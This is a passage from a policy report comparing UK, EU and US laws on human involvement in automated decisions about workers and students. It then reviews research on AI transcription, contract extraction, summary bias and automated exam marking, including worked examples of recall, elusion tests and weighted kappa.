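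Article 22B keeps stricter rules for special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation may make a significant decision automatically based on this data only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision is necessary for a contract or authorised by law and also serves a substantial public interest. Employers therefore have to be careful with scoring systems that read whole applications, since an applicant may mention a disability in a covering letter.

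Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated, including those that must also meet the conditions of Article 22B. The organisation must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer can therefore either involve a person meaningfully in each decision, in which case these articles do not apply, or automate the decision and provide the safeguards.

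The two options can require very different amounts of staff time. In the earlier example, 9,500 of 10,000 applicants received a rejection without anyone weighing their application. Spending three minutes on each of these applications before rejecting it would take a recruiter 475 hours. If the employer instead automated the rejections openly, and 2% of the rejected applicants asked for a twenty-minute review, the reviews would take about 63 hours.

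An employer that follows the law therefore has a strong financial reason to automate decisions and offer reviews. That may be good if the system is accurate, and it is at least more honest than paying people to approve rejections they have not considered. But the employer saves money by not reviewing the 98% who do not ask, some of whom will also have been wrongly rejected. Huq's worry that appeals favour people with more education and money applies here too.

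Ofqual's rules forbid exam boards in England from using fully automated marking, even where data protection law might allow it.

Organisations still have to make this choice without final guidance. The ICO published a draft for consultation on 31 March 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, with a statutory code of practice to follow. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The regulator still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November. Clear guidance would help, since the ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

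### Discipline and dismissal in California

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions about students or workers, so most specific rules come from states and cities. California has gone furthest towards requiring a human decision, though only for discipline and dismissal.

California's first attempt failed in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, whose scope included hiring and promotion, according to HR Dive. Newsom objected that it imposed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Senator Jerry McNerney returned with a narrower bill, SB 947, which leaves out hiring. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. It is the first law of its kind in the country, according to McNerney's office in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

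Under the text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on one, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. A dismissed employee must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result.

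Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing someone for long periods of inactivity. A reviewer who speaks to the supervisor may learn that the scanner was broken. But the law also allows the reviewer to check only the scanner data that the software used, which will show the same inactivity. The requirement to corroborate the recommendation therefore does almost nothing to catch such errors unless the reviewer seeks independent evidence.

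The law also does not define "primarily", though it partly makes up for this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that a system played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. However, the fixed civil penalty is only $500 per violation, and a union agreement can waive the law if it provides other protection from algorithmic management. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have let workers sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

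### Hiring and admissions in California and Colorado

Two more sets of rules take effect on 1 January 2027, one under California's privacy law and one in Colorado. Both cover employment and education, but they treat human involvement very differently.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these conditions is not met, the business must tell people beforehand how the system works and let them either opt out of it or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

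In hiring and admissions, a business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system solely to assess whether someone can do the job or the course, and if the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many vendors would describe their fit scores this way. The rules also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, and the underlying privacy law does not cover public universities or most non-profit ones.

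Colorado's law has a wider scope. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a system that "materially influences" a decision, for instance by scoring or ranking people in a way that affects the outcome. The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. An employer whose recruiters carefully consider every fit score may therefore fall outside California's rules but still have duties in Colorado, unless it can show that the scores did not affect the outcome.

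Colorado's approach is better in one respect. If human involvement exempts a decision from the law entirely, employers have a reason to add a reviewer who meets the legal test only on paper, and regulators then have to find out what the reviewer actually did. Colorado's employers gain less from adding such a reviewer, though they may also gain less from adding a good one.

Colorado's law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, as long as they produce no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. Before using a system the law covers, an employer must give notice, which can be a prominent public posting. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the employer must explain the system's role. The applicant may then correct factual errors in their data and ask for "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".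 An employer with 9,500 rejected applicants might argue that little human review is commercially reasonable.

The statute requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to consider the relevant primary evidence, and to have enough information to understand which factors produced the output. It also requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output." This effectively bans rubber-stamping, but a regulator would have trouble proving a breach from a single case, because a reviewer who agrees with the system may have checked everything carefully. A pattern of agreement across many cases would be stronger evidence, particularly if the reviewer also approved plainly wrong results.

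Schools and universities covered by the federal student-records law can use their existing complaint and appeal procedures. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state law, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year of this work, which it expected to require two-fifths of a full-time post.

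The start date is not completely certain. This law replaced a stricter one from 2024 that never took effect. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the 2024 law in April 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law too. The detailed rules were still an interim draft in late October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies should have at least twelve months to prepare once the rules are final. The attorney general's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

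### Notice, bias audits and discrimination law

Other American rules let employers automate decisions but try to prevent discrimination. Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination against a protected group in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. It also bars them from using postcodes as a substitute for a protected characteristic and requires them to give notice when they use AI for these decisions. An older Illinois law requires an applicant's consent before AI analyses their video interview. Neither law gives applicants a right to a human decision.

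California's civil rights rules on employment, in force since October 2025, have a similar aim. They clarify that ordinary discrimination law applies to automated systems, and they require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Whether an employer tested its system for bias can matter in court. The lawsuits against the hiring-software companies Workday and Eightfold also rest on general laws about discrimination and consumer reports.

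New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how it scores them. The employer must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, which the employer does not have to provide.

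New York City's rules cover an automated hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters have more influence than the tool and that the law does not apply. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell which.

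### Contracts between businesses

Contract review between companies falls largely outside these laws. If software wrongly accepts a supplier's change to a liability clause, the company that loses money is not a data subject under the GDPR or a consumer under Colorado's law. Annex III of the AI Act does not list commercial contract review either. The company may automate the final decision, subject to contract law and, where lawyers are involved, their professional duties.

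If a contract contains personal data, such as the names and salaries of staff who will move to a new supplier, the general rules on handling such data apply. An automated decision on whether to accept a self-employed contractor's terms may also be a significant decision about an individual. An employer that uses AI to set the terms of someone's employment contract is making an employment decision, whichever department runs the software.

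### The laws compared

| Law | What it covers | What it demands | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems in education and employment | Competent human oversight and notice, but no human decision in each case | 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant, solely automated decisions about individuals | A human decision unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, review on request | 25 May 2018 |
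| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C | Significant, solely automated decisions about individuals | Notice and review on request; stricter conditions for special category data | 5 February 2026 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Human corroboration before the decision if the employer relies primarily on a system, and notice | 1 July 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions that larger businesses make without human involvement | Notice, and an opt-out or human appeal, with an exception for some hiring and admissions | 1 January 2027 |
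| California civil rights rules | Discrimination through automated systems in employment | Record-keeping; no human decision or review | 1 October 2025 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decisions in education, employment and other fields that a system materially influences | Notice, and review on request where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal | Notice, and a ban on discriminatory use | 1 January 2026 |
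| New York City Local Law 144 | Tools that screen people for jobs and promotions | Notice and a yearly bias audit | Enforced from 5 July 2023 |

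## Preprocessing: extracting, transcribing, sorting and summarising documents

The EU AI Act and Colorado's law both exempt many tools that only do preprocessing, but the person who makes the final decision often works from the prepared material alone. If a transcript contains the wrong number or a summary leaves out an illness, even a careful reviewer with full authority will base the decision on wrong or incomplete facts.

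### Transcribing handwriting

A transcript of a handwritten answer leaves out the crossings-out, the doubtful characters and the layout of the page, so an examiner or marking system working from it cannot take them into account. Recognition software built on a language model uses the surrounding words to guess unclear words. This helps with most documents, but in an exam it may correct a mistake that the examiner needs to see. Williamson warns that such software may also reorder what a student wrote, or produce different transcripts of the same page on different runs.

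In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) measured how often models correct wrong arithmetic when transcribing handwriting. They built false equations from recorded pen strokes, so they knew what each digit was meant to be. In their example, the page shows 37 × 9 = 533, but the model writes the correct answer, 333. A model could also produce this correction by simply misreading the 5 as a 3, so they used each model's other misreadings to estimate how many such corrections would occur by chance.

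Each model read 300 false equations three times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna corrected 31 of the 900 readings, against 4 expected by chance, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 corrected 11, against 1.6 expected. GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 10, against 2.9 expected, which was too few for a firm conclusion. Ten smaller open models corrected between 0.9% and 8% of their readings. These open models almost never corrected the same equations in typed form, and they usually read the digit correctly when asked for it alone. The models mostly changed the digit while writing out the whole equation, rather than misreading it.

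If a fifth of students' answers were wrong, models with these rates would turn between 2 and 16 of every 1,000 answers from wrong to right. These rates are for clean images of single equations. On photographs of longer handwritten solutions, the open models replaced a wrong value with the correct one in 7% to 32% of readings.

When a transcription tool corrects a student's mistake, the change is hard to catch later because the transcript makes sense. Students may not report it either, because they have much less reason to report an error that earned them a mark than one that lowered their grade. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) describes a system that recognised about 98% of handwritten exam answers correctly. Only three of 61 exams would have received a worse grade, and the students caught all three when they reviewed their results.

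AI transcripts of longer work contain more errors, though most do not affect the grade. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 513 handwritten homework solutions from a university course on electrical circuits. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro made at least one error in 37.6% of its transcripts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 80.7%. Only 7.6% of Gemini's errors and 18.1% of Claude's led to a grading error. On this homework, Gemini's transcripts were almost as useful for grading as transcripts corrected by experts. The same AI grader's deductions matched the experts' exactly for 74.3% of solutions when it used Gemini's transcripts, 74.5% when it used the corrected ones and 59.8% when it used Claude's.

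AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, found that when a student changed an answer on a multiple-choice paper, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes could not tell which option the student had finally chosen.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to correct anything. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini silently corrected a student's "3 + 2 = 6" in one of three runs, and stopped doing so after researchers added this instruction. The approach was less reliable in other studies. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) reports that a similar instruction reduced rewriting by roughly 30% to 50% in two small models but slightly increased errors on clean text. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tried one on their ten open models, all ten made fewer corrections, but six still made clearly more than chance would explain.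 Showing the models one symbol at a time worked better, but removed useful context, and accuracy on correct equations fell by at least 24 percentage points.

### Extracting fields and clauses

Extraction software converts a contract to text, runs a preset query for each field or clause, and returns an answer or "not found". A lawyer who reads only these answers may miss an exception or definition elsewhere in the contract that changes what a clause means. The software can also miss a clause, report one that does not exist, or find the right clause and misstate it.

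Much of the research uses one collection of contracts, *CUAD*. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) worked with dozens of legal experts to mark the passages that a person ought to review in 510 commercial contracts, making more than 13,000 annotations across 41 types of clause. They saw substantial room for improvement in how the models of the time performed.

*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) re-examined one of these older models on 102 of the contracts. Tekin set the model's thresholds to aim for 90% of the relevant passages, and it found 82.2%. To find them, it returned 30,464 pieces of text, about 300 per contract, and only a fifth of these matched a passage the experts had marked. CUAD's official formula, which counts several matches to the same passage only once, gives a precision of 8.2%. When a contract had no clause of a given type, the model still returned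 something 45.4% of the time.

Language models produce far fewer false alarms. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on all 510 contracts. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses that were present and wrongly reported 11.8% of the absent ones. Gemini missed only 4.5% but wrongly reported 19.1%. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, but a buyer of extraction software still has to decide whether missed clauses or false alarms are worse.

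*Thomson* (2026) describes a test of contract proofreading that prioritises finding errors over avoiding false warnings, on the grounds that a false warning is easy to dismiss and a missed error does more harm. This reasoning holds for a handful of warnings, but at 300 per contract and ten seconds each, a lawyer would spend 50 minutes on one contract, mostly dismissing irrelevant text.

Software may also find the right clause but get its content wrong. According to Yadav and Gurugubelli, this happened in about half of the clauses that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly detected. The rate was about 30% for dates and 65% to 70% for amounts and obligations. A lawyer would probably have counted fewer errors, because the judge was another AI model that treated any lost exception as an error. But if a supplier must compensate the buyer for certain claims "except as provided in Section 4.2", and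 the extracted version omits those words, the buyer's manager may approve the contract believing it gives more protection than it does.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice to use AI. Law firms often want a model that runs on their own computers, so that confidential contracts stay in-house. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) compared 19 models on CUAD and measured how often each wrongly answered "no related clause". The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.1% for GPT-4.1, but 30.6% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model. A firm that chooses such a model for confidentiality may therefore miss more clauses.

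Software can miss common clauses as well as obscure ones. Artificial Lawyer's *'Missed-MFN-Gate' and AI Contract Review* (2025) discusses a comparison of four legal AI tools in which three missed a fairly standard "most favoured nation" clause, which promises a party terms at least as good as anyone else's. The fourth tool and the human lawyer found it. The clause was important, but a single example is little evidence of overall error rates.

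### Recall, precision and the elusion test

Suppose a company is buying another firm and wants to know which of that firm's 200 contracts contain a change-of-control clause. Such a clause may let the other party end the contract if the firm gets a new owner. Forty of the contracts contain one. An AI tool flags 44 contracts, 36 of them correctly.

| | Clause present | Clause absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
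| Flagged | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 152 | 156 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The tool's recall is 36 out of 40, or 90%, and its precision is 36 out of 44, or 82%. The buyer's lawyers can work out the precision by reading the 44 flagged contracts. They can't work out the recall this way, because they don't know that 40 contracts are relevant.

An *elusion test* addresses this. Lawyers read a random sample of the discarded pile and estimate what share of it is relevant. In this example, the true share is 4 out of 156, or 2.6%. If they read 30 of the 156 contracts, the chance that they miss all four relevant ones is

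(126 × 125 × 124 × 123) / (156 × 155 × 154 × 153) ≈ 42%.

Finding nothing in the sample is therefore weak evidence that the tool found everything. If the tool had missed 13 clauses, its recall would be only 73%, but a sample of 30 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The lawyers would need to read 82 contracts, more than half the pile, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four missed clauses.

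The test is more efficient for large collections. If 2.6% of a pile of 10,000 contracts were relevant, a random sample of about 115 would have a 95% chance of including at least one relevant contract.

A low elusion rate can also mislead when relevant contracts are rare. If only five of the 200 contracts contained the clause and the tool found one, the other four could be among the 156 discarded contracts, as before. The elusion rate would still be 2.6%, but recall would be 20%. Lawyers should therefore compare the estimated number of missed contracts with the number found.

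### Sorting and removing duplicates

A company that buys another typically receives a "data room", a large collection of the seller's documents. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, which assigns each document to one or more of 72 types so that it reaches the right specialist. The specialist then sees an organised folder and may never open the other folders.

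The researchers tested the sorting on 76 and 73 documents from two real German deals. With extra reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 ranked the correct type first for 98.1% of documents in the first data room and 95.2% in the second. The smallest version of the model, without extra reasoning, did so for only 66.5% and 72.6%. A second suggestion can help a lot. Without extra reasoning, the full model ranked the correct type first for 84.2% of documents in the first data room, and in the top two for 98.7%.

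One sorting error can cause several others. In LEXI, a document's type determines which information the software tries to extract from it. If the system files a loan agreement as a supply contract and nobody corrects it, the software may never extract the repayment terms and the finance specialist may never see the document. Similarly, if hiring software files an application under the wrong vacancy, the applicant may lose to people qualified for a different job.

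Software can check whether two files are identical, so removing exact duplicates is safe, but removing near-duplicates is riskier. Two versions of a 40-page contract may differ only in whether they limit the supplier's liability to £100,000 or £1 million. Software that compares overall wording will find them almost identical and may keep the wrong one. Likewise, an applicant may submit a second CV to correct one qualification. Grouping similar documents and highlighting the differences is safer than deleting any, though somebody then has to read the differences and work out which version is current.

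### Summarising

A summary rewords the original and leaves most of it out, so it can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether models summarise men's and women's needs differently. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to create gender-swapped copies of social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. Each copy had to have the same number of sentences as the original and, excluding words such as "Mr" and "she", the same number of words in each sentence. Four models then summarised the originals and copies at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Since each pair described the same needs, consistent differences between the summaries must have come from the models.

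Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in its themes or words, but Gemma, a Google model released in the same year, did. Gemma used physical health terms 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, and mental health terms 3,623 times for men and 3,351 times for women. It described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. These average differences are modest, but some differences between individual summaries are large. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the corresponding summary for a woman mentioned only "health complications".

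Rickman also searched the summaries for diagnoses that did not appear in the records, and found 18 in about 1.6 million checks. Gemma's main fault was therefore leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing men's. Such omissions matter because social workers use these records to judge how much care someone needs and how urgently. The study used small models from 2024 and records of at most 500 words, and did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care. It also did not compare the models with human summarisers, who may be biased too. It does show that two models of similar size and age can behave very differently, so an organisation has to test the one it plans to use.

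### Safeguards and their costs

Links to the source help most with invented or distorted information. Hübers and colleagues had LEXI give a quotation and page number with every answer and label the answer as copied or inferred. The software then searches the document for the quotation and highlights it only if it finds it, so a lawyer can check the answer without reading the whole document. In an early test, all 41 extracted answers were correct, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%, and the test did not check the quotations. Links do little to reveal omissions, because the software cannot link to a clause it failed to find.

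Reviewers should also be able to open the original. For a short exam answer, the exam board can show the scan beside the transcript. For a long contract or care record, reading the original takes most of the time the software was supposed to save, so organisations need a rule for when to read it. Sun and colleagues had a model look for likely transcription errors and sent only the uncertain cases, 3.3% of all solutions, to a teaching assistant. An AI grader reassessed the others under review. With transcripts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact agreement with expert deductions rose from 69.9% to 74.4%. But the process covered only solutions that had lost marks, so it could not catch a correction in the transcript that had given a student full marks.

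Omissions take the most work to find, because somebody has to read material that the software left out. Staff need to sample what sorting and extraction discarded, and compare a random selection of summaries with the full records. Organisations can also repeat Rickman's experiment on their own system by changing one characteristic in a set of records and comparing the summaries. This can reveal bias without staff having to read every record, but it will not reveal facts that the system leaves out for everyone.

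Finally, an organisation can ban evaluative adjectives and ratings from summaries. If a summary describes an applicant as "strong" or a patient's needs as "complex", the reviewer may adopt that judgement before reading the facts. LEXI similarly leaves risk ratings to lawyers and forbids the model that drafts the report to change them. The ban should not cover adjectives that state essential facts, such as "exclusive" for a licence. A social worker's opinion that a home is unsafe also belongs in the summary if it is attributed to the social worker.

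The summary left out the delirium and chest infection, and banning adjectives would not have restored them. A fixed template that requires every diagnosis in the record would be more likely to include them, but it would make summaries longer. It would also need space for relevant facts that its designer did not anticipate, such as the professor's broken leg.

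## Marking exams and essays against a mark scheme

Once an exam board has an accurate transcript of a student's answer, it has to mark the answer. Software can do this in five main ways, which differ in how they incorporate examiners' judgement, whether the same answer always earns the same mark, and whether anyone can explain the mark.

### Five routes from an answer to a mark

Williamson labels the routes A to E. On route A, a scoring engine applies rules that examiners have written. The examiners make all the judgements when they write those rules, such as which misspellings of "oxygen" still earn the mark.

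Route B is the older kind of trained model, which combines features that people choose, sometimes more than a thousand. Human judgement enters through both the marks examiners gave the training answers and the choice of features. Designers may be tempted to include answer length just because it brings the model's marks closer to the examiners'.

Route C trains a neural network from scratch on marked answers, and the network learns its own features. Route D takes an existing language model, such as Google's BERT, and trains it further on marked answers. On both routes, the examiners' judgement shapes the model only through the marks they gave.

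On route E, an examiner gives a general language model the mark scheme, perhaps with a few marked examples, and asks for a mark. The judgement is in the mark scheme and the instructions. Williamson points out that telling a model to apply a mark scheme does not make the scheme part of the model.

| Route | Where human judgement enters | Same answer, same mark? | Can anyone explain the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
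| A. Fixed rules | The rules | Yes | Yes |
| B. Model using chosen features | The choice of features and the marked answers | Yes | Yes, an expert can |
| C. Neural network trained on marked answers | The marked answers | Yes | Not directly |
| D. Fine-tuned language model | The marked answers | Not necessarily, but more often than on route E | Not directly |
| E. General language model given the mark scheme | The mark scheme and instructions | Not necessarily | Not directly |

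A system can give the same answer the same mark on every run and still give a different mark to an equally good answer that uses a synonym. On route E, the provider may also update the model without announcing it, so an exam board would have to make sure that the same version marks the whole exam.

A language model will give reasons for a mark, and a student may find them useful, but as with hiring scores, the reasons may not describe how the model reached the mark. Tools that highlight the most influential words can also mislead. On route B, an expert can work out exactly how much each feature contributed, but a student may not be satisfied to learn that the mark depended partly on average sentence length.

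Routes B, C and D normally need marked answers to the question that the system will mark. They suit tests that set similar tasks year after year, and automated essay scoring is well established in the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and in TOEFL, a test of English. They are much less suited to exam boards in England, which set new questions each session. A compromise is to train one model on several related questions. Williamson cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which models trained for a single essay question still tended to mark it better than general models. General models have improved since, so a board would have to repeat the comparison.

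### Measuring agreement with examiners

Most evidence about these systems comes from comparing their marks with an examiner's. The simplest measure is *exact agreement*, the share of answers to which both give the same mark. It treats a one-mark difference the same as a ten-mark difference, and it does not correct for agreement by chance.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* deals with both problems. It gives larger disagreements more weight and compares the total with what random pairing of the marks would produce:

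κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of answers to which the examiner gave mark i and the system gave mark j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the same marks were paired at random, and k is the number of possible marks. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random pairing.

Suppose an examiner and a system both mark 100 answers to a question worth two marks:

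| | System: 0 | System: 1 | System: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner: 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Examiner: 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Examiner: 2 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

Exact agreement is 80%. With three possible marks, a difference of one mark has a weight of 1/4 and a difference of two has a weight of 1. All 20 disagreements are by one mark, so the observed weighted disagreement is 0.20 × 1/4 = 0.05. If the marks were paired at random, 50% of answers would be one mark apart and 12% would be two marks apart, giving a weighted disagreement of 0.50 × 1/4 + 0.12 = 0.245. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.05/0.245, or about 0.80.

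If half of those 20 disagreements were by two marks and the row and column totals stayed the same, exact agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would fall to 0.49.

The *standardised mean difference* measures whether a system is generous or harsh overall. It is the system's average mark minus the examiner's, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the marks are spread. Correlation doesn't detect consistent generosity or harshness, because software that gave every script five more marks than the examiner did would still correlate perfectly with the examiner.

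None of these measures has a generally accepted pass mark. Williamson reports guidance from ETS, a US testing organisation, that the right threshold depends on the test and on how people will use the scores. A kappa of 0.70 is poor if two examiners reach 0.90 on the same answers and good if they reach 0.65.

### An AI agent marks a university exam

In April 2026, AlGhamdi tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a real midterm exam in computer graphics at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the Opus 5.5 that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested on handwriting. The exam was worth 20 marks, and students wrote their answers by hand in a mixture of Arabic and English.

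Sixty students agreed to let the AI agent mark their papers. After a single instruction, the agent read the mark scheme and the marking rules, divided nearly all the papers among ten copies of itself, and finished in about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, had already marked 20 of the papers without seeing the agent's marks.

The AI's and the lecturer's totals had a correlation of 0.97, so the two ranked the papers in nearly the same order. But the AI gave 0.68 marks more on average (12.13 compared with 11.45). With a standard deviation of about 2.8, that is a standardised mean difference of roughly 0.25. For about 95% of papers, one would expect the AI's total to fall between 0.7 marks below the lecturer's and 2 marks above it.

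The totals conceal large differences between types of question:

| Type of question | Exact agreement | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 99% | 0.98 |
| Short written answer | 65% | 0.73 |
| Drawing | 55% | 0.74 |
| Analysis | 62% | 0.67 |
| Evaluation of competing arguments | 59% | 0.65 |

Exact agreement can also hide a failure on a single question. It was 60% on both one part of the evaluation question and one part of an analysis question, but kappa was 0.71 on the first and only 0.15 on the second, where the AI's marks were little better than the same marks shuffled among the students.

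The AI was fairly consistent with itself. It marked another 15 papers twice, a week apart, and the average changed by 0.18 marks. One paper's total changed by two marks, but no paper crossed a grade boundary.

The published figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat. Before calculating them, AlGhamdi reviewed the disagreements and changed 18 marks, 11 of the lecturer's and 7 of the AI's. Most of these changes brought the two sets of marks closer together, but the lecturer and the AI had originally differed by half a mark or more on 116 of the 440 marks, so most disagreements remained. A bigger problem is that only one person marked the papers. The AI matched the lecturer on only 59% of the evaluation marks, but if a second lecturer would have matched the first no more often, the AI did as well as could be expected.

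Results elsewhere vary widely. AlGhamdi cites Emirtekin's (2025) review of 49 studies of marking with language models, in which quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. Perš and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to mark handwritten engineering quizzes that included circuit diagrams, and the marks differed from the lecturers' by an average of about 8 points out of 100.

Even the direction of the bias varies. Wang and colleagues (2025) compared four models with human markers on 4,315 essays and found the models harsher. Morjaria and colleagues (2024) found ChatGPT too generous on short medical answers, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but the excess disappeared when they gave it a mark scheme written for the specific question. An exam board therefore has to measure the bias for each model, question and mark scheme instead of applying one fixed correction.

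### Why small biases matter near a grade boundary

An excess of 0.68 marks can change a student's grade only if the lecturer's mark is just below a boundary. The pass mark on AlGhamdi's exam was 10. The AI's excess averaged 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If it follows a normal curve, which fits the study's data reasonably well, the AI has about a 60% chance of passing a student to whom the lecturer gave 9.5, and about a 4% chance of failing one to whom the lecturer gave 10.5.

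Subtracting 0.68 from every AI mark would remove the average bias, but not the variation around it. Each of the two students would then have a 23% chance of getting the wrong result by the lecturer's standard. That would be an improvement overall, but not for the student with 10.5, whose risk of failing would rise from 4% to 23%.

A harsh system instead fails students who deserve to pass. AlGhamdi describes a 2024 study by Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk in which GPT-4 marked 252 thermodynamics exams. When the AI passed a student, it was right about 95% of the time, but it passed only about half of the students who deserved to pass. The board could have trusted the passes but would have needed a person to check every fail.

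Having a person check every paper near a grade boundary, as a safeguard, can mean checking almost all of them. AlGhamdi told the AI to flag any total within two marks of the boundaries for a pass (10), a B (14) and an A (17), which covered every total from 8 to 19. The AI flagged 46 of the 60 papers, mostly for being near a boundary rather than for uncertain marking. Longer exams have more marks between boundaries, so a narrow band would catch a smaller share of students.

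### Agreement and validity

A mark is *valid* to the extent that it reflects the knowledge or skill the exam is supposed to measure. Agreement with examiners is important evidence of validity, and often the only evidence a developer provides, but it doesn't prove it. A system can agree with examiners for the wrong reason, like the model in the earlier example that predicts marks from length. That model's marks will become inaccurate once students find out and write longer essays.

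Williamson explains that an exam board could make four claims for a marking system: that it predicts the mark an examiner would give, that it complements examiners by judging some aspects better and others worse, that it replicates what examiners do, including their faults, or that it improves on them. High agreement with examiners alone supports only the claim that the system predicts their marks. It can't support the claim that the system improves on them, because a system that corrected examiners' mistakes would have to disagree with them.

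The quality of the human marks also limits how much agreement with them can prove. If examiners reward neat but shallow essays, a system that matches them perfectly has the same fault. This applies even to route E, which does not learn from examiners' marks, because the board will normally judge it by comparing its marks with theirs.

The analysis question with the low kappa in AlGhamdi's study asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice about refresh rates and frame rates. It tested whether they could apply the two terms, but the AI tended to give marks to students who had defined them correctly without dealing with the advice. Similarly, when Flodén (2025) had the much older ChatGPT 3.5 mark 463 answers by master's students, the model's main fault was to accept answers to a related but different question.

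Consistency does not show validity either. Xue and colleagues (2026) had five language models mark the same answers repeatedly and found that a model's consistency did not correlate with its accuracy.

Better evidence comes from testing which features of an answer change the mark a system gives. An exam board can take an answer that earned full marks, rewrite it in plainer language and see whether the mark changes. It can also pad a weak answer with technical terms, or submit a fluent answer to a different question. It can then check whether the system's marks correlate with other evidence of the same ability, such as students' results on another part of the exam.

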